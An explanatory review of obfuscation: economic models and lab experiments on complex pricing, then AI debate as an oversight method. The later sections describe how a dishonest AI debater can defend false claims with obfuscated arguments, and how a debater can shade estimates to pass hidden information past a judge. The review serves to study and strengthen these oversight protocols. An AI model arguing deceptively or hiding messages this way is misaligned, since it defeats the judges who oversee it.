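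### When obfuscation costs money

A seller can delay buyers for free by not helping them, for instance by leaving a list of fees off its website. Other delays cost the seller money, such as when it has to relabel mattresses for each shop or deal with complaints about complicated bank fees.

Ellison and Wolitzky returned to their first model, with convex search costs, and assumed that sellers have to pay to add delay. If the unavoidable shopping time alone is enough to deter a second visit at the monopoly price, sellers add no delay and prices are the same as before. Otherwise, the top price is below the monopoly level, provided that buyers purchase less as the price rises.

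The earlier example of Diamond's result shows why. Cutting the monopoly price from $20 to $19.90 lowered the profit per visitor only from $100 to $99.99. A visitor who finds a lower price has less reason to leave, so the seller can spend less on delay. For a small enough price cut, this saving is larger than the lost profit. The argument fails when every buyer wants exactly one unit at any price up to $1, because the seller then loses a full cent on every sale for each cent cut from the price.

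Sellers with the lowest prices don't obfuscate, because their visitors have little to gain by looking further. A seller charging the top price adds the most delay. Between these extremes, delay rises steadily with price if obfuscation is cheap enough and buyers eventually find each extra minute of search unbearable.

If obfuscation costs sellers more, the pattern can be irregular. Ellison and Wolitzky computed an example with four sellers in which shopping suddenly becomes much more unpleasant after a certain total time. Sellers with the lowest prices add no delay, those with slightly higher prices add a little, and those with the highest prices add a lot. But sellers in a range just below the highest prices add no delay and let their visitors get a second quote. Some visitors come back because the second quote is worse, so these sellers lose less from the few missed sales than they would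 spend on a long delay. This does not work for sellers with the highest prices, because almost any second quote would be lower than theirs. A regulator therefore cannot assume that sellers with higher prices obfuscate more.

Some delays save the seller money, such as the wait when a company employs too few people to answer the phone. The model implies that sellers would always take such savings, which is clearly wrong. Ellison and Wolitzky pointed out that Bank of America would not gain by cutting its customer service staff to one person, because callers would hang up before getting through.

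### More sellers and shorter delays

A monopolist has no reason to obfuscate, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Obfuscation in these models therefore results from competition, but more competition does not always produce more of it. For the model with free delay and convex search costs, Ellison and Wolitzky proved that once the number of sellers is above some threshold, further entry shifts the range of possible delays downward. The proof covers equilibria in which all sellers add the same delay.

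The example can be extended to *n* sellers. If each buyer wants one unit and would pay up to $1, the probability that a seller charges *p* dollars or less is

F(p) = 1 − [ ((1 − μ) / (nμ)) × (1/p − 1) ]^(1/(n − 1))

For a buyer facing the top price, a second search must cost at least $1 minus the average price. The table is an illustration calculated from this formula, assuming 30% of buyers are informed. The last column assumes, as before, that *t* minutes of shopping cost *t* + *t*²/100 cents.

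| Sellers | Average price, uninformed buyers | Average price, informed buyers | Second-search cost needed | Shortest visit that deters a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.72 | $0.65 | $0.28 | 18.0 minutes |
| 3 | $0.75 | $0.59 | $0.25 | 16.8 minutes |
| 4 | $0.77 | $0.54 | $0.23 | 15.7 minutes |
| 10 | $0.84 | $0.37 | $0.16 | 11.7 minutes |

With more rivals, a seller is less likely to be the cheapest, so it relies more on the uninformed buyers who happen to visit and usually charges more. A buyer who finds a price of $1 then has less to gain from another visit, because the next price will probably be high too, so sellers can keep the buyer with less delay.

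In this example, uninformed buyers pay more as the number of sellers grows, while informed buyers pay less. The average across all buyers stays at 70 cents, so shorter visits do not indicate lower prices.

Having more informed buyers, by contrast, lengthens visits. If half of the buyers were informed instead of 30%, the average price charged by two sellers would fall from 72 cents to 55 cents. A buyer quoted the top price would then expect to save 45 cents by getting a second quote, and visits would have to last about 26 minutes instead of 18. Ellison and Wolitzky showed that uninformed buyers can still benefit, because the lower prices are worth more to them than the extra time.

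In Carlin's model, more rivals lead to more complexity, because a seller that is unlikely to be the cheapest gains by confusing buyers throughout the market. In Ellison and Wolitzky's model, sellers cannot change how many buyers are informed. A seller's delay affects only the buyers who visit it, and they have less reason to leave when prices elsewhere are high. The two results also concern different quantities, namely how often sellers choose complexity in Carlin's model and how much delay they add in Ellison and Wolitzky's.

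### Search costs that buyers can see in advance

Wilson (2010), in *Ordered search and equilibrium obfuscation*, showed that one of two sellers may choose to be hard to find even if buyers know this before they set out. Buyers who dislike searching go to the other seller first. That seller can then charge them more and has less reason to compete for the informed buyers. The hard-to-find seller wins most of the informed buyers with lower prices, whereas in Ellison and Wolitzky's models obfuscation usually goes with higher prices. If 70% of buyers dislike searching and everyone would pay up to $1, the easy-to-find seller earns 70 cents per buyer in the market and the hard-to-find one earns 21 cents. Both would earn nothing if search were free. Wilson suggested that this might explain why the insurer Direct Line left the UK's price comparison sites and advertised that it had done so. The strategy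 works only if the seller can commit to being hard to find before prices are set, and simulations gave tentative evidence that it becomes less common with more competitors.

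## Market experiments and field data

The models of Carlin and of Ellison and Wolitzky predict that sellers who can obfuscate will charge more than cost, but they depend on strong assumptions about buyers. Economists have tested such assumptions by paying people to act as buyers and sellers in small laboratory markets. The experimenter sets each product's value to the buyer, so unusual taste can't explain a bad purchase.

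### Splitting one price into sixteen parts

Beckett's main experiment for the CFPB had 216 participants, about 20 years old on average, who traded at Gettysburg College. Each market had two sellers and two buyers. An object cost its seller 100 tokens to make and was worth 800 tokens to a buyer. Sellers posted a single price in some markets and a price in eight or sixteen parts in others, where buyers had to add up the parts to find the total. Sellers could press a button to split a total automatically, so complicating a price took no effort.

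Each group played twelve rounds of each kind of market. After every round, participants saw both sellers' totals, and the computer then randomly reassigned them to new markets and roles. A timer showed a suggested limit of about a minute for each decision, but nothing happened if participants took longer.

Buyers chose the more expensive seller 1.2% of the time with single prices, 12.3% with eight-part prices and 17.8% with sixteen-part prices. The average price they paid rose from 159 tokens to 236 and then 272. Compared with single prices, sixteen-part prices cost buyers about 18% of their gains from trade and nearly tripled the sellers' profit per sale.

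Practice did not clearly reduce mistakes, although sellers' learning may have offset buyers' learning. Participants who scored higher on a numeracy test did not make fewer mistakes either.

Sellers used most of the complexity available. Beckett measured it with Shannon entropy, which here is higher when the parts of a price are more varied. A seller asking 360 tokens could set eight parts of 45 each, which scores zero bits, or parts of 10, 20 and so on up to 80, which scores the maximum of three bits. Prices averaged 2.7 bits out of three with eight parts and 3.15 out of four with sixteen.

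To see why prices stayed high, Beckett used the buyers' choices to estimate a seller's best reply to a given rival. Suppose the rival charges 101 tokens, just above cost, in the simplest possible form. If both sellers can post only a single price, the best reply is also to charge 101. If they can split the price into sixteen parts, the best reply is to charge 115 and make the price as complicated as possible, because enough buyers will choose it by mistake. But if the rival's price is high and complicated, the best reply is a lower and simpler price.

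Beckett found no combination of price and complexity that both sellers would stick to. This result resembles Carlin's model, in which sellers randomise, although Beckett did not look for a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

Prices also stayed high after the complexity that had raised them was removed. Groups that switched to single prices from sixteen-part prices started at an average of 268 tokens, compared with 220 for groups that switched from eight-part prices. For this reason, Beckett's price averages use only the first kind of market each group played, which leaves six sessions for each kind.

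### Whether confused buyers choose at random

Beckett's data count against the assumption that confused buyers choose sellers at random. When the gap between the two sellers' total prices narrowed by 10 tokens, the chance of a mistake rose by about 1.9 percentage points, even after Beckett controlled for complexity. Many buyers who got the sums wrong must still have had a rough idea of which seller was cheaper.

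Kalayci (2011), in *Essays in Behavioral Industrial Organization*, replaced human buyers with computer programs and showed that buyer confusion makes a large difference to what sellers can charge. The experiment comes from an early version of *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*. Each of two sellers could split a price into as many as three fees, and the total was the first fee plus twice the second plus three times the third. For example, fees of 24, 5 and 2 made a total of 40. Buyers had ten seconds to choose.

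Some of the programs made mistakes the way Carlin's model assumes. If both sellers used one fee, these programs bought from the more expensive seller 5% of the time. Each extra fee raised this by five percentage points, however far apart the prices were. The programs made mistakes about as often as the human buyers did (15% and 14% of the time), but lost an average of 3.8 points a round from them, compared with 1.3 for the humans.

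Prices were similar in the two kinds of market for the first ten rounds. Then sellers facing the programs began to raise their prices, and kept raising them until the experiment ended after thirty rounds. They could charge a program a very high price and still make an occasional sale, whereas people usually noticed when one offer was much worse.

The evidence is mixed on Carlin's prediction that more expensive sellers use more complex prices. When sellers faced these programs, the more expensive seller used three fees 49% of the time and the cheaper one 25%. With human buyers, the figures were 44% and 43%. Earlier sessions with human buyers had shown a difference, 32% against 12%, but it shrank as sellers gained experience. Beckett's sellers tended to make higher prices more complicated, with a correlation of 0.39 for eight parts and 0.25 for sixteen.

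Buyers' mistakes were still enough to keep prices up. In the last ten rounds, sellers facing human buyers charged about 22 points, while those facing programs that always bought the cheaper offer charged about 13. Giving human buyers 45 seconds instead of ten cut their mistakes from 8% to 2%, but prices hardly changed. Kalayci pointed out that even with so few mistakes, the more expensive seller made some profit.

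*Buyer confusion and market prices* (Kalayci and Potters, 2011) reports a similar experiment in which sellers obscured the quality of a product instead of its price. A seller could spread the quality over up to five attributes, each with a different weight, and buyers had fifteen seconds to choose. In the thesis version, buyers made a mistake about 30% of the time and lost about 6% of what they could have earned.

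Prices were higher when products had more attributes if the buyers were human, but not if they were programs that always chose the better offer. This rules out the possibility that sellers used complexity to signal to one another to keep prices high.

The two experiments also suggest that the confusion technology is concave. In the quality experiment, the chance of a mistake rose by about 35 percentage points once either seller used more than one attribute, and further attributes made little difference. In the fee experiment, a seller's extra fees had less effect if the rival already used several. In Chioveanu's model, when the technology is concave, new sellers push the confused share towards its maximum. The experiments could not test this because they had only two sellers.

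### More sellers, more mistakes and lower prices

Beckett varied the number of sellers in a second experiment with 192 participants. Each market had two buyers and either two or four sellers, who posted either single prices or sixteen-part prices. Beckett expected buyers to make more mistakes with four sellers, but did not predict whether sixteen-part prices would rise or fall, because confusion might raise them while competition lowered them.

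The table gives the results, with prices in tokens. The confused share is a new estimate, not Beckett's own, based on Beckett's mistake rates as explained below.

| Market | Mistakes | Implied confused share | Average price asked | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, single price | 5.6% | 11% | 243 | 206 |
| Four sellers, single price | 14.6% | 19% | 175 | 126 |
| Two sellers, sixteen parts | 14.4% | 29% | 399 | 348 |
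| Four sellers, sixteen parts | 27.8% | 37% | 239 | 165 |

With sixteen-part prices, going from two sellers to four nearly doubled the rate of buyers' mistakes but more than halved the average price they paid. Competition lowered prices so much that mistakes mattered less. A buyer who picked one of the four sellers at random would have paid 239 tokens on average, far less than the 348 that buyers actually paid with two sellers.

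The extra amount that buyers paid because of complexity was also smaller with more sellers. With two sellers, the average price paid was 143 tokens (69%) higher with sixteen parts than with one. With four sellers, it was 38 tokens (31%) higher. The difference between 143 and 38 tokens could be due to chance. Beckett's summary gives 38% instead of 31%, which doesn't match the average prices.

These averages are imprecise, since each combination was the first market played in only about four sessions. The average price in markets with two sellers and sixteen-part prices was 272 tokens in Beckett's first experiment and 348 in the second, although the rules were the same. But the four-seller average of 165 is much lower than even 272.

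The rise in mistakes is harder to interpret, because a buyer who chooses at random misses the cheapest offer half the time with two sellers and three quarters of the time with four. Dividing the mistake rates by these fractions gives the confused shares in the table, which estimate how many buyers choose at random. This assumes that each buyer either finds the cheapest offer or is equally likely to pick any seller, and that no sellers tie for the lowest price.

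On these assumptions, the confused share in sixteen-part markets rises from about 29% to 37%, a much smaller increase than that in mistakes, which nearly double. Based on Beckett's standard errors, this eight-point rise has a standard error of about six percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Going from two sellers to four also raises the confused share by eight percentage points with single prices, where buyers have nothing to add up. Splitting the price into sixteen parts adds about 18 points with either number of sellers. Buyers made more mistakes when there were more sellers, but this calculation gives no evidence that complexity itself became more confusing.

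Surprisingly, buyers failed to pick the lowest of four plainly displayed prices 14.6% of the time. They may not have cared much, because prices in these markets were often close to cost, and saving 10 tokens was worth less than two cents at the first experiment's exchange rate of 550 tokens to the dollar.

Small price gaps are probably not the whole explanation, because the number of sellers still predicted mistakes after Beckett controlled for the gaps and for complexity. Some buyers may have compared only some of the offers. A buyer who correctly adds up two of four price lists and ignores the others will miss the cheapest seller half the time, but still do better than someone choosing at random.

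Kalayci compared markets with two and three sellers and found no statistically significant difference in how often buyers made mistakes. When sellers could obscure quality, buyers made mistakes 29% of the time with two sellers and 31% with three. When sellers could split prices into fees, the rates were 8% and 12%.

The same adjustment for chance implies that the confused share fell from 58% to about 47% in the quality experiment and rose from 16% to 18% in the fee experiment. These estimates are rougher than those for Beckett's data because Kalayci also counted buying nothing as a mistake when a purchase was worthwhile.

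Kalayci's experiments also test Carlin's prediction that each seller chooses complexity more often as the number of sellers grows. Sellers used an average of 2.6 attributes in two-seller markets and 2.7 in three-seller markets, and an average of 1.7 fees in both. Prices nevertheless fell with a third seller, from 37 points to 24 in the quality experiment and from 23 to 17 in the fee experiment, and buyers were better off.

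This is weak evidence against Carlin's prediction. The probability of choosing complexity rises only from 0.50 to 0.58 in Carlin's formula when the number of sellers goes from two to three, and Kalayci had only four independent groups for each number of sellers. Kalayci later added markets with five sellers, for which the formula gives 0.67, and again found no difference in complexity. Beckett reported prices and mistakes for the second experiment, but not how complicated each seller's prices were, so it does not settle whether Carlin's prediction holds.

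### Buyers who avoid complicated products

Some real buyers learn to avoid complicated offers, unlike the confused buyers in Carlin's model. Fehr and Wu (2025) found in *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* that this learning can sometimes drive complexity out of a market.

Each experimental market had six sellers and ten buyers, who traded imaginary phones for twenty rounds. Each seller advertised a price for a basic phone and could add up to six extra features, each with its own value and price. A buyer had to take all the features that came with a phone, but could see them only by clicking through one at a time, with a two-second wait between clicks. Every second of shopping cost the buyer a little money.

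In one version of the experiment, the extra features created no gains from trade. Sellers could use them only to divide up the price and make the phone harder to evaluate. Half of these markets stayed complicated, and sellers in them kept a substantial share of the gains from trade. In the other half, complexity declined over time until buyers received almost all the gains. Fehr and Wu found that buyers in these simpler markets avoided phones with many features, even after controlling for the phones' total value and price.

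Buyers noticed that phones with more features were usually worse deals, so it made sense for them to avoid complicated phones. Edwards's model, in which some confused buyers prefer the simpler offer, describes such a market better than Carlin's does. Half the markets stayed complicated, though, so buyers' dislike of complexity makes obfuscation harder to sustain but doesn't reliably end it.

Beckett's buyers had a similar reason to avoid complicated prices, which tended to be higher. But most sellers made their offers nearly as complex as they could, so buyers seldom had a simple one to choose instead. Beckett also cites an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which people systematically misjudged complex disclosures, even in a very simple setting, so obfuscation could be profitable.

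In another version of Fehr and Wu's experiment, the extra features, like a camera upgrade or an extended warranty might be, were worth more to buyers than they cost to make. Phones with more features were usually better deals, so buyers had little reason to avoid them. Complexity stayed high, and sellers kept about a third of the gains that buyers would have received if prices had equalled cost.

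These sellers made most of their profit on the features. In an earlier version of the paper, also called *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets*, Fehr and Wu (2021) reported that competition pushed the advertised price of the basic phone below its cost. Sellers put the best features at the top of the list and the worst at the bottom, where buyers often didn't look. Fehr and Wu attributed 63% of the buyers' losses to high prices, which affected even the best phone on offer, and 37% to buyers not finding that phone.

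When the computer showed buyers the overall value of each phone, sellers could no longer obfuscate, and prices fell to cost within a few rounds. The participants and the number of sellers, six, were the same as in the complicated market, where sellers still made profits. Fehr and Wu did not vary the number of sellers, so their results do not show whether adding more would have reduced profits in the complicated market.

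In about 40% of cases in the experiment, buyers looked at the features of at most one phone. In many others they looked at two or more, whereas in Ellison and Wolitzky's models with free delay, every uninformed buyer stops at the first seller. These comparisons limited what sellers could charge for features. When Fehr and Wu made search more expensive, buyers looked at fewer phones and fewer features, and sellers raised the prices of the features, as search models predict.

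### Evidence from real markets

Real buyers make large mistakes too. Kalayci cites a study by Wilson and Waddams Price of UK households that switched electricity supplier. On average, these households got only a quarter to a half of the savings available to them, and 20% to 30% of them switched to a worse deal.

In Ellison and Ellison's 2009 study of online memory sellers, a low price on the basic module also increased sales of better ones. Sellers can therefore compete fiercely on the advertised price and still earn high margins on upgrades, much as they did in Fehr and Wu's laboratory. This finding does not show whether each seller would obfuscate more if there were more sellers.

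Retail investments show a similar pattern. According to Fehr and Wu, Célérier and Vallée found in 2017 that products advertising higher returns tended to be more complex and riskier for customers, and earned larger margins for the firms that sold them. This fits the idea that sellers use complexity to protect their profits. But the study compares different products, and complex investments may differ from simple ones in other ways that matter to customers. It also doesn't compare markets with different numbers of sellers.

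Two studies address competition more directly, and their findings differ. Miravete's 2013 study of the early US mobile phone industry, as Fehr and Wu summarise it, suggests that competition did not encourage obfuscation. This agrees with Kalayci's experiments but not with Carlin's prediction. Kalayci cites a study of S&P 500 index funds by Hortaçsu and Syverson, in which the distribution of prices shifted upwards as new funds entered the market between 1995 and 1999. Kalayci noted that nobody had established whether confusion was the reason.

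Obfuscation can also damage a seller's reputation, as Chiles found in research on US hotels that hid surcharges, cited by Fehr and Wu. Fehr and Wu's own experiment could not capture this effect because the sellers were anonymous. Beckett's participants likewise moved to a new market after every round, so buyers could not punish a seller later for a confusing price. Such experiments may therefore overstate how profitable obfuscation is for a company that depends on returning customers.

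Laboratories offer control in exchange. Fehr and Wu could watch the same people trade with and without obfuscation. In field data, products with complex prices often differ in other ways too, and their customers may also differ. Researchers also rarely know what a product was worth to each customer, so they often cannot tell whether a choice was a mistake or a preference.

An experiment with real consumers can avoid some of these problems. Beckett describes one that Carpenter and colleagues published in 2021, in which some financial products were worse than an alternative in at least one respect and better in none. Consumers were more likely to choose these inferior products when the price disclosures listed charges separately instead of combining them.

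## Theory of the flawed step in debate

A buyer in Beckett's experiment could always find the true price by adding sixteen numbers. The judge in an AI debate may face an argument with a million steps, and relies on the opposing debater to point out which step to check.

The earlier debate about counting primes is an example of recursive debate, in which Alice keeps splitting whichever sub-claim Bob disputes until the judge can check what is left.

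*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate of this kind about a large change to a computer program. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob objects to one step, which relies on a code library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

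Recursion saves Alice a lot of writing. Suppose a full justification has a million steps, divided into a thousand parts of a thousand steps each. Alice lists the parts, Bob picks one, and she writes out only that part, so she writes 2,000 lines instead of a million. AI systems may need to shorten their arguments this way because they can reach answers by shortcuts that people cannot follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises the possibility that a justification people could follow would be about as long as a system's entire training data.

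All of this depends on Bob picking a part that contains the mistake.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the obfuscated arguments problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The debaters disagree about whether it is prime. The honest debater runs a primality test, a quick calculation that can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The first step of the honest argument is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test is always right when it reports that a number is not prime.

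The dishonest debater says the number is prime, picks a number *X*, and argues that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these steps is false, but doesn't know which. Anyone who could reliably tell on which side of *X* the smaller factor lies could find it in about a thousand rounds by repeating the question with new values of *X*. No known algorithm can factor such numbers efficiently, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

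Barnes and Christiano also gave a general recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater argues for a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then adds more sub-claims of the same kind. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is false is 99.9%. The debater doesn't need to know which one is false, and a few substantial false assumptions are enough to defend a false answer.

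The RSA example is a simplification, and Barnes and Christiano didn't think it would defeat a debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about the primality test is much easier than factoring, so any mistake in the proof would have been found. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about subjects like physics, where human debaters had produced flawed arguments without such an obvious giveaway.

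### The same objection to a sound argument

The honest debater can only reply that one of the dishonest debater's steps must be wrong. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the primality test works. If both debaters break their steps down further, every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, and so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

If a judge accepts this objection whenever a debater raises it, they will reject every long argument, including the sound ones, but if they ignore it, they will accept false ones. The honest debater could answer the objection by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw that existed. But the debater may not know whether that is true, or may know it only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to turn into an argument.

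Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any of their many steps fails, but this is also true of many honest arguments. An obfuscated argument differs from the way its author would reach the conclusion, but an honest expert's argument also differs from the expert's own reasoning, because a layperson can't check intuition and the expert has to replace it with explicit steps.

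To accept a long argument, a judge must also be extremely confident in each step. If a judge is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, the judge would have to be about 99.99% sure of each step. Barnes and Christiano examined honest physics arguments in which the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. They thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

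### One flaw in a thousand steps

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is flawed and the judge checks ten steps at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 1%. If 100 steps are flawed, the chance of finding at least one is about 65%. For an even chance of finding a flaw, the judge would have to check 500 steps in the first case and seven in the second.

A capable opponent can do much better than checking steps at random. If Bob can always tell which half of the argument contains the flaw, he reaches it in about ten splits, because halving 1,000 steps ten times leaves about one. But a single wrong choice leads him into a half without the flaw. If Bob is right 90% of the time at each split, he makes all ten choices correctly about 35% of the time. If he guesses at each split, he reaches the flaw about 0.1% of the time, which is no better than checking one step at random.

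| Bob's accuracy at each split | Reaches the flaw in 1,000 steps | Reaches the flaw in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Repeating the debate helps only if Bob's mistakes vary from one debate to the next. If he then has a 35% chance of finding the flaw in each debate, he would find it within ten debates about 99% of the time. Obfuscation is so effective because it can reduce a skilled opponent to guessing, and a Bob who guesses would need about 700 debates for an even chance of finding the flaw.

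Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws. A random search can find them if the argument is short enough, or if it stays correct unless many steps are wrong. Limiting debaters to realistic computing power reduces the problems that debate can solve from the complexity class PSPACE to the class MA. MA contains the problems whose written solutions a fast checker can verify using random choices.

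*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of the things debate would need to help make very powerful AI systems safe.

### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided obfuscation by giving up recursion. As in the example of the drafted law, Alice writes out every step in a form a person could judge, and the judge checks only the step Bob disputes.

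With this method, the judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows only in proportion to *T* log *T*, slightly faster than the argument's length. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

Bob can find the flaw because he can check every step himself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed that both debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about any step. Bob therefore does the work of finding the flaw, which at most means going through the whole argument, while the judge checks only a single step. The honest side needs enough computing power to write or read the full argument, so the method doesn't help when the human-readable version is too long to produce.

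The protocol also has a version for questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study as clearly flawed. She has to estimate what fraction of people would agree, say three quarters. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to what she estimated.

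The number of people the judge has to ask depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in these judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured this sensitivity with a number *K*. If no judgment's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* times that amount. The number of judgments needed grows with *K*², so the method saves little if *K* is large. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

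Alice also has some leeway in this version, because the judge rules against her only if her estimate is off by more than a set tolerance. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed that she can use this leeway to pass on information unrelated to the question by shading her estimates slightly up or down, and still usually win. The amount she reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They proposed an additional check for small discrepancies that persist from round to round.

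*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for all the problems that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question. Suppose a calculation consists of about a million simple logical operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads about 20 bits to locate that operation and three more for its two inputs and its result.

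This result greatly reduces the human input that debate requires, but it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where the mistake is. The model therefore includes the judge's effort to read and check the argument but omits the effort of finding the mistake, which makes obfuscation possible.

Another idea is to make Alice show that she can solve problems like those in her sub-claims. "Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments" suggests that Bob could challenge her with related problems he has constructed so that he knows the answers. In the RSA example, he might multiply two primes of his own and ask Alice where the factors lie. If she can't tell, the judge has a reason to distrust her claims about RSA-2048. According to the post, this approach works in some cases and fails in others.

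### Debating probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate is still recursive but doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced it in 2025, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026. Alice, the prover, splits each claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. Alice then chooses which sub-claim to pursue and is rewarded for catching errors in Bob's estimates.

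The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The computer draws an answer at random using Bob's probability, and Alice receives a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they are connected. For example, he can say that exactly one of them is false without saying which.
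4. The computer uses these probabilities to mark each sub-claim true or false at random, and an agreed rule turns the results into a verdict on the current claim. Alice gains the gap between this verdict and Bob's earlier probability if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats from step 2.
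6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the claim is true, and this decision replaces the random verdict.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes rise by the same factor each round, so the judge's decision carries the most weight.

An invented example shows how this protects Bob from obfuscation. Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 100 steps, split into ten groups of ten. One step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one group is flawed, so he gives each group a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks a group, and Bob gives each of its steps a 99% chance of being correct.

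Suppose Alice says that 99% is too low, and the judge checks a step she has picked blindly. In 99 debates out of 100 the step is right and she gains 0.01. In the other she loses 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. Saying that 99% is too high would do no better. Bob's estimates are also consistent with one another, so she gains nothing on average from the earlier rounds. She would have received the reward in step 1 if she had admitted that the claim was false.

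Alice could profit if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw was. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can prevent this by using probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. He needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a limited factor. But that factor grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims in each round. One part of it is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

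The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so it cannot be run in practice. Developers would have to hope that training finds such a strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommended updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her current strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the broader objection that even when debate can certify the answers to a class of problems, a judge may not be able to use it to teach a model to solve them.

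### Why sound arguments have to be stable

Bob can also misuse his probabilities against a sound argument. Suppose all 100 of Alice's steps are right, but Bob gives the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim, yet his estimate for each step is only one percentage point too low. Alice knows every step is right, but she can gain only 0.01 when the judge checks one.

Whether Bob benefits from this depends on the stakes. If they rise fourfold each round, an honest Bob would have given Alice a reward of 1/64, or about 0.016, in step 1. By lying, he gives her only 0.01. He therefore does better by claiming that one of her steps is wrong, even though none is.

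The stability condition prevents this. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each sub-claim by up to a small amount changes the probability of the claim they support by at most ρ times that amount. If all ten sub-claims must be true, ρ is 10, because Bob can make the claim certainly false by lowering the probability of each by ten points. If 66 out of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority, ρ is about 4. To make that claim certainly false, Bob would have to lower the probability of at least one paper by about 25 points.

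If both levels of Alice's argument had a ρ of 4 and Bob lied about the main claim, he would have to be off by at least 25 points on some group and at least 6.25 points on some step in that group. Alice would follow the largest error and gain at least 0.0625 from the judge's decision, four times what she would have received from an honest Bob, so Bob would do better by telling the truth.

Alice could also make the ten-by-ten argument work if the stakes rose tenfold each round. But her reward for an honest answer would then fall from 0.016 to 0.001, which is hard to detect in training. The stakes therefore have to match the least stable arguments that developers want to accept, and accepting very unstable ones takes many more debates.

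Stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, an honest Alice can lose with a correct argument, so people may miss out on a right answer. Even then, a dishonest Alice gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument, because Bob can protect himself with cautious estimates.

Alice needs only one stable way to make her case, even if she knows many unstable ones. Requiring stability suits questions that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence, such as whether a drug works, but it suits mathematical proofs badly because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical sub-claims and use debate for the rest.

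Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version, then joined as co-authors. The corrected definition of stability limits changes in the probability of each sub-claim on its own, rather than its probability given the others.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should substantially change people's views about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The stability condition supports her caution because it excludes the long chains of necessary steps that led her and Christiano to raise the problem.

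### Letting Bob object to fragile arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that covers the same problems. Bob first calculates how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors in her sub-claims. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, she loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

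Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. If Alice's claim is false and the sensitivity limit is ρ, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim in each round. Over d rounds, his chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can check is at least 1 in ρ^d.

For example, suppose that Alice's argument has three levels, that each claim needs a majority of its 99 sub-claims to be true, and that she says two thirds of them are. The full argument has 970,299 statements at the lowest level. Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in a single debate, so about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching it.

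This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof covers only his average result over many questions. The new protocol also spares Bob the enormous calculations that accurate probabilities could require.

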